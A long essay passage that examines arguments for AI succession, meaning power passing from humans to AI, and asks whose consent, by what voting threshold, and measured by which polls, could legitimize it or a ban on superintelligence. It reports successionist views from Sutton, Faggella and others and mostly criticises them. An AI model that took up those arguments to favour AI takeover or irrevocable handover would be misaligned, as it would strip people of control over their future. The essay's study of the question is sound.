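Richard Sutton shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
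2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AI or to humans enhanced by AI. If he is right, a public that voted against succession could not prevent it. But his first step describes politics as it is now. The signatories of the 2025 statement are trying to create the agreement he says is missing, and its absence today doesn't prove that they will fail. Inevitability would not remove the need for consent either, just as the certainty that a patient will someday die does not allow a doctor to hasten the death without asking.

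Sutton also wants people to welcome the change. He told Patel that the shift from living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to designed minds is a major stage in the history of the universe. He said people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily give power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and he warned against feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first". But most people's lack of influence could just as well be a reason to give them more.

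Later in the interview, Sutton said it was very important that any change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is the closest he comes to a consent condition. He did not explain how it fits with a succession that will happen anyway, or what would happen to people who refused. It is also hard to reconcile with his answer in a press interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

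Sutton's politics would leave little room for a public veto. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" for both AI and people, and recommends decentralized cooperation instead. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he describes such cooperation as more robust than a common purpose. It works well for trade, where people can turn down offers they dislike, but a person cannot turn down a superintelligence that somebody else has built and that governs everyone.

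### Faggella and the worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, wants developers to aim for what he calls a worthy successor. According to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so capable and wise that people would be glad to let it, instead of humanity, decide "the future path of life itself." He has held symposiums on the idea, including one in a San Francisco mansion and another at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025.

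Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the New York meeting. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that work on American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and said the room was probably the only one in the country where most people disagreed with him.

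The guests disagreed about what should come next. Over drinks, a biologist hoped to merge people with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Vox could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot tell how much influence these two have.

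Faggella's writing gives the public a larger role than the symposium might suggest. In *The International Governance of AI*, he argues that without a deliberate global effort, countries will race to build superhuman AI and may destroy humanity in a war over it. He proposes an international body whose two main jobs would be to keep a "map" of possible futures, marking those humanity prefers, and to set standards for developing the technology and detect violations. The map would need "buy-in from the global populace" as well as from national leaders. He also thinks such cooperation would be easier if more countries were democracies.

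Faggella uses the same word as the 2025 statement, but he would ask the public a different question. He believes that every species either dies out or turns into something else, and that people can slow and guide this process but not stop it. The public would help choose the kind of successor and the route to it, but could not choose to have no successor. Under the 2025 statement, the public can refuse superintelligence for as long as it likes. Faggella admits that agreement on the best futures is "probably impossible", and he does not say what the governing body should do without it.

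He may since have widened the question to one that allows the public to refuse. The London Futurists podcast describes his idea of a "Political Singularity" as the moment when the public sees that the most important political question is whether humanity should create AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions.

### If worth alone decides

Sutton's call for voluntary change and Faggella's call for buy-in both stop short of the purest successionist position, which runs as follows:

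1. Whether AI should replace humanity depends only on how much the successor would be worth compared with humanity.
2. A vote does not change what either is worth.
3. Therefore a vote can neither justify a bad successor nor forbid a good one.

Many opponents of AI succession would accept half of this conclusion, that public consent is not enough to justify succession. If the public came to love an AI system that had no experiences and voted to leave it the world, the system would still have no experiences.

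The other half is much harder to accept, because it would let a company install a good enough successor over the objections of eight billion people. Being right about what is valuable does not give anyone the right to decide for others. A couple may be certain, and correct, that they would raise their neighbours' daughter better than her parents do, but they still have no right to take her. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. A successionist could reply that a great enough gain in value overrides people's right to decide, as a firefighter may break down a door to save a family. But the firefighter rescues people who already exist, while a successor that doesn't yet exist loses nothing if people decide not to build it.

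Somebody would also have to judge the successor's worth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly separate individuals, and he considers whether they would be conscious and care about art and philosophy. Nobody can yet reliably test an AI for consciousness. The guests in New York, who mostly favoured a successor, could not agree on whether it should include any humans. Without a vote, the system's owners would probably decide these questions.

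Vox itself objects that value is "always value to someone", so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humanity could be worth less. That would defeat the first step of the argument, but it relies on a disputed theory of value. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery argues without such a theory in *Why I am not a successionist*. She would prefer a future in which people's actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they spread more slowly and there was less "objective" good in total. She agrees that a worthy successor is worth attempting if human extinction is nearly certain, but she rejects choosing AI over human descendants on the grounds that it would be better.

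In 2015, Vox recounts, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The charge would have force if people were mistreating conscious AIs that already existed, since favouring one's own kind doesn't excuse cruelty. But leaving the future to one's descendants is more like leaving a house to one's children, which doesn't wrong a stranger who would have looked after it better.

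Panickssery also reports the objection that if she is glad apes evolved into humans, she should accept an accurate simulation that carries the same process further and faster. But humans are the ones who gained from that earlier change, so their gladness does not show that the apes had any reason to want it.

### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposes an explanation for successionism's appeal. People who build advanced AI want to think well of themselves, but many also believe their work could end in catastrophe. An ideology that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable eases this tension without requiring them to quit. Kulveit expects such ideas to spread for that reason, whether or not they are true.

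Kulveit's account weakens any appeal to how many AI insiders have come to support succession, because their agreement would be likely even if the arguments were poor. It does not refute the arguments themselves, since people can have a motive for believing something true. Surgeons have a professional interest in believing that operations work, and many operations do. Humans likewise have an obvious motive for believing that humanity deserves to continue.

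### Technologies that nobody voted for

The critics' case against the ban does not depend on the idea of a worthy successor. One of their objections is that the public condition sets a standard no earlier technology had to meet. One commenter made this point by doubting that fire or mobile phones could have passed the statement's test. Two years before the statement, Nora Belrose made a related argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*, that anyone who wants to pause AI bears the burden of proof because governments do not pause most new technologies.

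The history is less one-sided than this suggests. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never opened it, because about 50.5 percent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. The statement's defenders can also point out that most technologies did not threaten everyone at once. Early cars killed people, but countries could add speed limits and driving tests as the deaths mounted. If a superintelligence killed everyone or took control for good, nobody could add rules afterwards. Belrose's burden of proof fits technologies whose harms people can correct, and the two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is one of them.

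Another complaint is that a consent test favours whatever exists already. Under the 2025 statement, a split or undecided public leaves the ban in place without a vote to keep it. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this kind of bias. The test is to ask people who oppose a change whether they would also oppose a change in the opposite direction and, if so, why the present position is best. Here, the question is whether a public that already had a safe superintelligence, and the medicine it had discovered, would vote to give them up. If it would not, today's reluctance may be partly due to habit. It may also be partly due to risk, which Bostrom and Ord accept as a good reason to keep things as they are. Unlike a public that already had a safe system, people voting today do not know whether they would survive the launch.

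### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates what people alive today might lose if superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares developing it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

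His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to about 33 percent.

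Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in the launch's danger outweighs the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. It is longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly, and if the risk is extreme and hardly falls at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself, so he often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. He says waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence.

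None of these models includes public agreement, but they suggest a serious objection to requiring it. If safety research had done all it could and scientists agreed that the system was controllable, waiting five more years for the public to agree would not make the system any safer. At the present rate, about 310 million people would die during those years, though superintelligence could not have saved all of them, because treatments take time to develop and distribute.

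The calculation leaves out consent, although the patient in Bostrom's surgical comparison agrees to the operation. A surgeon may not operate on a whole ward without asking, even if the average patient would live longer. Averages can also hide the risk of death. Launching with a 96 percent chance of killing everyone would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Allowing for such caution somewhat lengthens the delays he recommends.

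He also recognises that no single launch date suits everybody. Other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. In *Full speed ahead*, however, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, aged 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

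In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the length and quality of life of people alive today. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that people also want things this omits, such as happy lives for their children. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the paper's stance was the correct one, only that it might form part of a better view. His model does not support human extinction with AI heirs (outcome 4), because it treats the death of everyone alive as a total loss. Long and pleasant lives under an AI government that nobody could remove (outcome 3) would count as a success, because the model does not factor in who rules.

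### Who would enforce the ban

Dean Ball objected to the 2025 statement mainly because of how it would have to be enforced. According to Zvi, Ball thought that without worldwide coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that coordination strong enough to prevent this would mean a global organization with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view. Belrose had gone further and warned that the institutions needed for a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

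Max Tegmark answered Ball with the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. This is a fair point, because a country that keeps children out of its factories avoids most of the harm even if its neighbour does not, while one secret superintelligence project could endanger everyone. Another participant, Simeon, noted that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a central power. They do this with medicines and aircraft, but they can enforce those bans at home without inspecting their rivals' laboratories.

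This objection applies to the ban as a whole. A ban that scientific agreement alone could lift would need the same inspectors with the same powers. The public condition matters here mainly because it could make the ban, and therefore those powers, last longer. It would not help people who came to fear the inspectors more than the technology, because public support cannot end the ban without scientific agreement.

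## Whose consent would be needed

People who agree that public consent matters can disagree about who has to give it. Aguirre would leave the decision on an irrevocable handover (outcome 3) to humanity as a whole, only Americans elect the Congress that would vote on Sanders's bill, and Scher and colleagues would start with two governments. Each proposal implies a different demos, the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision. People who agree on the demos may still disagree about how much of it has to say yes.

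### A vote on who may vote

A vote cannot decide who belongs to its own electorate, because the electorate must be set before the vote begins. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Suppose the residents of a valley plan to vote on a dam, and people downstream, who would lose water, ask to vote too. The valley could hold a vote on whether to include them, but someone would first have to decide whether people downstream could take part in that vote.

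The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory has no answer to such disputes. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö (2007) thinks this goes too far, because a theory can describe who ought to take part even if no vote could produce that electorate.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). People usually defend national electorates by saying that neighbours with a shared history affect one another's lives. If that is the reason, Goodin argues, the electorate should include everyone whose interests a decision affects, wherever they live. A fishing quota may bind only a country's own fishermen, but it also changes the catch of foreign ones.

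Goodin rejects the most natural version of this principle, which gives a vote to those whom the decision actually affects. Who is affected depends on the result, so nobody could draw up the electoral roll until the vote was over. If the valley rejected the dam, people downstream would lose nothing, and so would turn out not to have been entitled to vote against it. He therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since voters could also put almost anything on the agenda, his principle would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts this as an ideal but not as a practical plan, so he suggests international law that would make countries compensate the outsiders they harm instead.

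The ideal seems far too broad for most decisions, but it is much easier to accept for superintelligence because the technology could change the life of anyone on Earth.

### One country deciding for everyone

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) discuss a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some regions milder weather and others worse storms. Fung and Gray suppose that the United States is well governed and its people fully support him. On the all-affected principle, people in the countries left worse off would still be entitled to a say.

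Suppose Americans held a referendum on AI succession and 90 percent approved. The United States has about 340 million people, roughly 4 percent of humanity. The other 96 percent would lose their say in the future without being asked. Goodin's substitute, compensation, would not help them much, because it cannot replace self-government and, after an irrevocable handover, they would have to claim it from the AI.

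*Defining the demos* offers a way to protect foreigners without giving them a vote. It argues that a group, like a person, may run its own affairs but may not injure others. On this view, a country could let AI run its own courts but could not authorize an AI that would take over a neighbouring country's courts.

The two approaches agree about succession but may disagree about a ban. A country that forbids superintelligence at home does not injure anyone abroad in the ordinary sense, so its own voters could decide. On Goodin's principle, a patient in Nigeria whom the technology might have cured has an interest in the ban, and so a claim to vote on it. Anyone who uses the principle to give the world a say over building superintelligence must also give the world a say over refusing to build it.

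In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin proposes a more practical arrangement, in which local electorates decide local matters and a higher tier of government handles those that cross borders. He expects existing voters to resist. Middle-class men in Britain who gained the vote in 1832 were reluctant to share it, and citizens of a country that led in AI might feel the same.

He also gives a reason to doubt that equal votes would be fair in a referendum on a single issue. One person, one vote works well when representatives handle many matters, because someone with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. A vote on succession alone would lack that balance. A woman of 90 might live under the AI for five years and a man of 20 for sixty, yet each would have one vote. Weighting votes by what people stand to lose would require an independent measure of their stakes, since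 voters who knew about the weighting would exaggerate them.

### How many would have to agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask what voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which votes she will win. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two costs. External costs, C, are what she expects to lose when others make decisions against her interests. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because then she can veto anything. Decision costs, D, are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement, and they rise as the rule becomes stricter. She should choose the number of people who must agree, K, that makes this sum as small as possible:

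C(K) + D(K)

Buchanan and Tullock find that the best voting rule varies with the decision, and that a simple majority has no special status. A fairly low threshold may be enough for clearing mosquito-breeding places. When a decision could take away people's basic rights or property, the harm they can expect from others' choices stays high until nearly everyone has to agree. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning, where changing the permitted use of one plot may need the agreement of almost all nearby owners.

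A simple model, not taken from their book, shows why irreversibility raises the threshold. Let u be the largest share of people whom the rest may overrule, which is about a half under majority rule and a tenth under a 90 percent rule. Each person overruled loses L. Suppose that reaching agreement costs d/u, where d is a constant, so the cost grows without limit as the rule approaches unanimity. Someone who is as likely as anyone else to end up in the minority then faces an expected cost of at most:

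uL + d/u

This is lowest when u = √(d/L). Suppose L is four times d for a decision that voters can reverse after four years. Then u is a half and majority rule is best. If the same decision bound them for 40 years, the loss would be ten times as large, u would fall to about 0.16, and the best rule would require about 84 percent to agree. A loss of 10,000 times d would require 99 percent. If no finite figure could express what dissenters lose, the best rule would be unanimity. The exact percentages depend on the assumed cost of agreement, but a larger loss always raises the threshold.

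Buchanan and Tullock's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, supports Przeworski's point that losers accept a vote because they expect to win later ones. A rational person accepts less than unanimity only if her gains over a long series of decisions, including the time and effort she saves on bargaining, make up for her losses. An irrevocable handover to AI would end the series, leaving no later decisions in which losers could recover.

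The model also assumes that people do not know which side they will be on, but with succession many already know. Someone who owns shares in an AI company, or who will die soon without a new treatment, has a reason to want a low threshold, while someone with young children may want a high one. They would therefore disagree about the rule as well as the proposal, and a vote to choose the rule would need its own rule. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge this regress and avoid it by assuming that everyone agrees when the first rule is chosen.

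For a world of about eight billion people, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Share that must agree | Most people the rest could overrule |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Just under 4 billion |
| Two-thirds | About 2.7 billion |
| 90 percent | 800 million |
| 99 percent | 80 million |
| All but one in a million | 8,000 |
| Everyone | None |

Even a 90 percent vote, which would be a landslide in any free election, would leave 800 million people opposed, more than the population of Europe. If unanimity were required and one person in a million refused, 8,000 people could veto something that everyone else wanted. Some would refuse on principle and others to get better terms. Buchanan and Tullock point out that under unanimity everybody needs each voter's consent, which only that voter can give, and the most stubborn do best. They think that the time and effort of bargaining in a large group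 could approach infinity.

Buchanan and Tullock allow people to leave a matter out of collective decision-making if every available decision rule would leave them worse off than having none. This is one reply to a successionist, who could argue that a threshold nobody can reach is useless and should be lowered. If humanity cannot agree on a successor, people can go on running their own affairs.

They could do so only if nobody built a successor anyway. Without a ban, any laboratory able to build one could decide for everyone. That is close to Buchanan and Tullock's "any person" rule, under which any individual may commit the whole group, and which has the highest external costs of any decision rule. Their reasoning therefore supports a very high threshold for permitting succession and a much lower one for a ban that later voters can lift. The main difficulty is that a ban might also cause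 irreversible losses, because people who died while it was in force could not vote again.

### A protected society for dissenters

Buchanan and Tullock propose compensating holdouts. If a factory's smoke damages nearby houses and stopping it is worth more than it costs, the residents can pay the owner enough to agree. Perhaps the supporters of succession could likewise offer dissenters a protected human society, with its own land, laws and elections, where people could keep having children while AI ran everything else.

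This would meet some objections. A farmer who wanted to live and raise his children under a government he could vote out might accept. Someone who objected to humanity losing its place in the world would still object, because people in the enclave would decide only what happened inside it. Dissenters would also be entitled to turn the offer down, and if no offer could win their agreement, the change would fail Buchanan and Tullock's test.

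Even a dissenter willing to accept the promise would need to know who would enforce it. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills of Dakota, and agreed that no later transfer of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. In 1877 Congress took the hills under an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

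The Sioux could at least take their claim to court, but people in the enclave would depend on the goodwill of a far more capable AI unless they kept enough power to make it honour the agreement. With that power, humans would still determine an important part of the future, and the succession would be incomplete.

The size of the minority also matters. Eight hundred million people could maintain universities and hospitals, but they would need a lot of land. A group of eight thousand would need very little land but could hardly train its own surgeons, so it might come to depend on the AI it had voted against.

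### People who do not exist yet

The decision would also affect who is born later. If everyone alive chose to be the last generation, the people who might have followed would never exist. Finneron-Burns thinks nobody owes these possible people a justification, and Tännsjö reaches a similar view by asking who could protest. He compares a future with no people, one with a few very happy people and one with many moderately happy people. Nobody exists to protest in the first, and the people in the other two have good lives and would not have lived if a different future had been chosen. On this view, human extinction with AI heirs (outcome 4) leaves no future humans with a complaint.

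Under an irrevocable handover (outcome 3), future people would exist and would live under a government they could not remove. Tännsjö's argument seems to imply that they would have no complaint either. Any major political decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who exists. A woman born under AI rule in 2150 would probably never have been born if voters had refused the handover. As long as her life is worth living, Tännsjö would say the voters' decision did not make her worse off.

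Someone born under AI rule can complain that her government gives her no vote without complaining about having been born. A man born into slavery might owe his existence to the slave trade, because his parents met on a plantation, but he would still have a complaint against whoever kept him enslaved. Her claim would be similar, though it might be weaker if the AI treated her well.

In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin gives future people a stronger position than Tännsjö does. He thinks they would ideally vote, but since they cannot, their interests limit what a present majority may legitimately do. He suggests a Commissioner for the Future to speak for them, because people's concern for their own descendants does not extend far enough. With two children per person and a new generation every 30 years, someone alive today would have 1,024 descendants in the generation born 300 years from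 now (Goodin mistakenly gives 256), and nobody can care much about each of them. He also holds that a people may give up sovereignty only to a government that responds democratically to its wishes. An AI that nobody could dismiss would not meet that condition.

Tännsjö still thinks voters should consider the future. In his view, an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular, so voters should try to work out what is morally right instead of adding up everyone's interests. This would give them a reason to vote carefully, but it would not extend the vote to anyone else.

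### What the living may dispose of

Edmund Burke and Thomas Jefferson disagreed about whether the world belongs to the people living in it. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke calls the living "temporary possessors and life-renters" who should not act as if they were the entire masters of what they inherit, or "cut off the entail". An entail is a legal arrangement that keeps an estate in one family by preventing the present holder from selling it. Burke describes society as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn. Even if the last generation unanimously chose to leave the Earth to AI, it would be permanently cutting off the entail.

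Jefferson thought the dead had no say. In a letter to James Madison dated September 6, 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment will be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

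Jefferson's view rules out an irrevocable handover at least as firmly as Burke's does, although it seems more favourable to a public that wants a successor. He argues that not even a whole nation can make a permanent law, so a handover would lapse after 19 years unless the next generation renewed it. He also thinks the power to repeal a law is not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can prevent a majority from using it. A handover that ended unless people renewed it would therefore be safer than one that continued until they cancelled it.

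They differ more over extinction with AI heirs. Under Jefferson's principle, a last generation would burden nobody, because no later generation would inherit its laws. But Jefferson also denies the dead any power over the earth, so a bequest to AI would bind no one once that generation had died. He says that where a society has no rules of inheritance, land goes to the first occupants. AIs could perhaps claim the earth on that basis, but not on the basis of a human vote.

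According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that living people who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe a debt for them. A generation that grew up with vaccines and libraries could repay that debt by passing them on. Whether passing them on to AI would count depends on whom the dead meant to benefit, and they are very unlikely to have had AI in mind.

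### Children

Children already exist, so nobody can dismiss their claims as those of merely possible people. They would also live with the decision longest. About 2.4 billion of the eight billion people alive are under 18. If only adults could vote and 90 percent of them approved, about 63 percent of everyone alive would have approved.

*Defining the demos* argues that only agents, those able to act and decide, can have a vote, even though others have interests too. That would exclude a baby and perhaps include a thoughtful 15-year-old. The usual substitute is for parents to vote with their children in mind, and Goodin mentions a proposal to give them extra votes. He suspects grandparents would be less self-interested than parents. That seems doubtful for superintelligence, because older people have more to gain from an early launch that might extend their lives.

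If Rousseau was right that parents cannot give away their children's liberty, parents voting on a child's behalf could properly approve only a handover that the child could later revoke. Waiting until today's children were adults would avoid the problem only if no more children were born.

### AI minds as voters

If some AI systems had interests of their own, the all-affected principle would give them a claim to vote on succession, since it would determine how they lived. *Defining the demos* would also require them to be agents. A system that could plan and argue but had no experiences might count as an agent but have no interests for a vote to protect.

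If AI systems could vote, whoever owned the computers they ran on could decide the result by making more copies. Suppose 90 percent of eight billion people voted against succession, with 7.2 billion opposed and 0.8 billion in favour. Just over 6.4 billion AI votes in favour would create a majority for succession, and 64 billion would meet even a 90 percent threshold. A unanimity rule would prevent this because a single human could still refuse, but it would also let a single AI block succession.

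Tännsjö describes a similar absurdity that would follow from giving possible people a vote. He imagines a choice between a future with ten billion very happy people and one with eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If all these possible people had representatives, the eleven billion would outvote the ten billion and bring about the worse future.

One safeguard would be to close the electoral roll before anyone proposed a vote, so that nobody could create AI voters to win it. But companies that expected a vote might rush to create them before the roll closed. If conscious AIs already existed by then, denying them the vote might resemble the British middle class refusing to share the vote after gaining it in 1832.

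A better safeguard might be to count humans and AIs separately and require the consent of both. Switzerland does something similar for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Under this rule, AI minds with interests of their own could refuse to govern, but they could not outvote the people they would govern. Human consent would be needed because humans would be giving up authority, and AI's willingness to accept that authority cannot replace their consent.

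## Whether public consent could be measured, informed and free

Counting human and AI votes separately protects people only if the human votes amount to valid consent. People who agree on whose consent is needed can still disagree about whether any real procedure could obtain it. A poll may record a passing mood, and a referendum may go to whichever side campaigned better. Voters may misunderstand what they are approving or have no practical way to refuse it.

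### Polls about a ban

Aguirre said that his institute had asked humanity about superintelligence, referring to a survey of 2,000 American adults. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed them online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and the margin of error was 2.2 points. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a working definition of buy-in, which the 2025 statement lacks.

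Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" and then chose whether and how its development should proceed. Sixty-four percent wanted it never to happen, or to happen only once someone had confirmed that the technology was safe and controllable, and were counted as not bought in. Sixteen percent wanted it to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and were counted as bought in. Another 16 percent were ambiguous.

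The 64 percent is made up of the 30 percent of all adults who said never and about 34 percent who wanted scientists to confirm first that superintelligence was safe. Hardin describes the whole 64 percent as wanting scientific agreement first, which omits the people who said never. If scientists did agree and everybody else accepted superintelligence, that 30 percent would still be opposed unless some of them changed their minds.

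Tegmark's figure of 95 percent against a race has a similar problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent, including about 11 percent who were content with normal business processes.

The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely US voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, in another survey with a margin of error of 4.7 points, and published the results in March. One item in its *AI Principles* (2026) proposed banning superintelligence until it had strong public support and most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. Sixty-nine percent agreed (45 percent strongly and 24 percent somewhat), 9 percent disagreed, and 24 percent were not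 sure.

These answers measure support for a ban. A voter who wants superintelligence banned until scientists agree hasn't consented to building it afterwards, let alone to being replaced by it, just as a patient who tells a surgeon to wait for scan results hasn't consented to the operation. People who want a permanent ban also had no good way to say so, because the item only let them agree or disagree with a temporary one.

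Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, since some people say yes to whatever a pollster reads out. Elsewhere in the survey, the Future of Life Institute avoided that problem by using pairs of opposing statements, but the broadest pair combined several issues. Statement A began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and also covered human control, child protection, privacy and corporate accountability. Statement B favoured fast progress with few rules. Eighty percent chose A and 10 percent chose B. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) presents this as a rejection of the "race to replace", but Statement B did not mention replacing anybody. A voter who cared only about privacy would have chosen A, and neither statement fit the views of a voter who wanted a carefully regulated AI successor.

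Other pollsters have shown how much the wording matters. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, used eight wordings to ask 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities found slightly less support than other pollsters had, which the researchers attributed partly to their more neutral framing.

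The margin shrinks further when a question mentions a possible drawback of regulation. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, lightly regulated AI or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Forty-three percent chose lightly regulated AI, 33 percent chose strict rules, and 23 percent were unsure.

Caution is still the more popular answer in all of these polls, so the institute is probably right about the direction of American opinion, but the size of the majority is much less certain. If a law defined strong buy-in as 70 percent support, a 19-point spread between wordings would let whoever wrote the question decide whether the condition of public consent was met.

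### Polls about handing over decisions

Pollsters do not appear to have asked a national public whether it would accept AI succession. They have asked about parts of it.

The closest item in the February survey was the statement that AI development must not severely limit humanity's options or "irreversibly reduce our agency over our future". Seventy-two percent agreed and 7 percent disagreed. In the 2025 survey, 65 percent called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent said the same of possible human extinction, but 23 percent called it a bad reason. Many of that 23 percent probably thought extinction too far-fetched to be a good argument, but the question does not distinguish them from people who did not mind extinction.

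For Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults in March about a narrower but very grave decision: whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to kill someone in war. Fifty-seven percent said no and 29 percent said yes. The size of the yes vote suggests that not everyone is reluctant to hand over grave decisions.

Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Even then, 81 percent wanted both AI and a person to read the scan, 14 percent wanted a person alone, and 3 percent wanted AI alone. People might therefore refuse to be governed by an AI even if it had proved better at governing than they are, though patients may change their minds as they get used to the tools. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found similar distrust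 of today's systems, with only 28.9 percent of Americans saying generative AI could operate in the public's best interest.

Opposing a ban is also different from supporting development. Zhang (2019) asked Americans whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, roughly defined as machines that could do nearly all paid work better than a typical person. Support was mixed, although respondents expected the technology to do more harm than good. To measure buy-in, a pollster would have to ask a question like Zhang's again after scientists had reached agreement.

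There is less evidence from outside the United States. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, cites YouGov polls from 2023 in which 74 percent wanted policy to stop AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Miotti founded ControlAI, which published some of those polls, and he gives British and American results together. Opinion in Asia may be quite different. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos interviewed people online, so its Chinese sample over-represented educated city dwellers, but a gap that wide makes American polls a poor guide to what people worldwide think.

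### What each procedure could establish

Poll respondents don't decide anything, so they have little reason to study the question first. Other procedures give people more reason to think or more power to decide, but each leaves something out.

| Procedure | What it could establish | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | What a sample of people think on a given day | Any decision, and any duty to become informed |
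| Legislature | A lawful decision after debate, which a later legislature can change | A mandate on this issue, because people vote for parties with many policies |
| Referendum | A recorded answer to one question from everyone who votes | Time to study it, and any chance to amend the proposal |
| Citizens' assembly | What a cross-section of people think after studying the evidence | Authority over everyone who was not in the room |
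| Treaty | Binding promises between governments | The agreement of the people whom those governments rule |

A legislature's mandate looks particularly weak at present. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 57 percent thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to handle the issue adequately. Congress, made up of those two parties, could lawfully lift a ban, but many Americans would not feel consulted.

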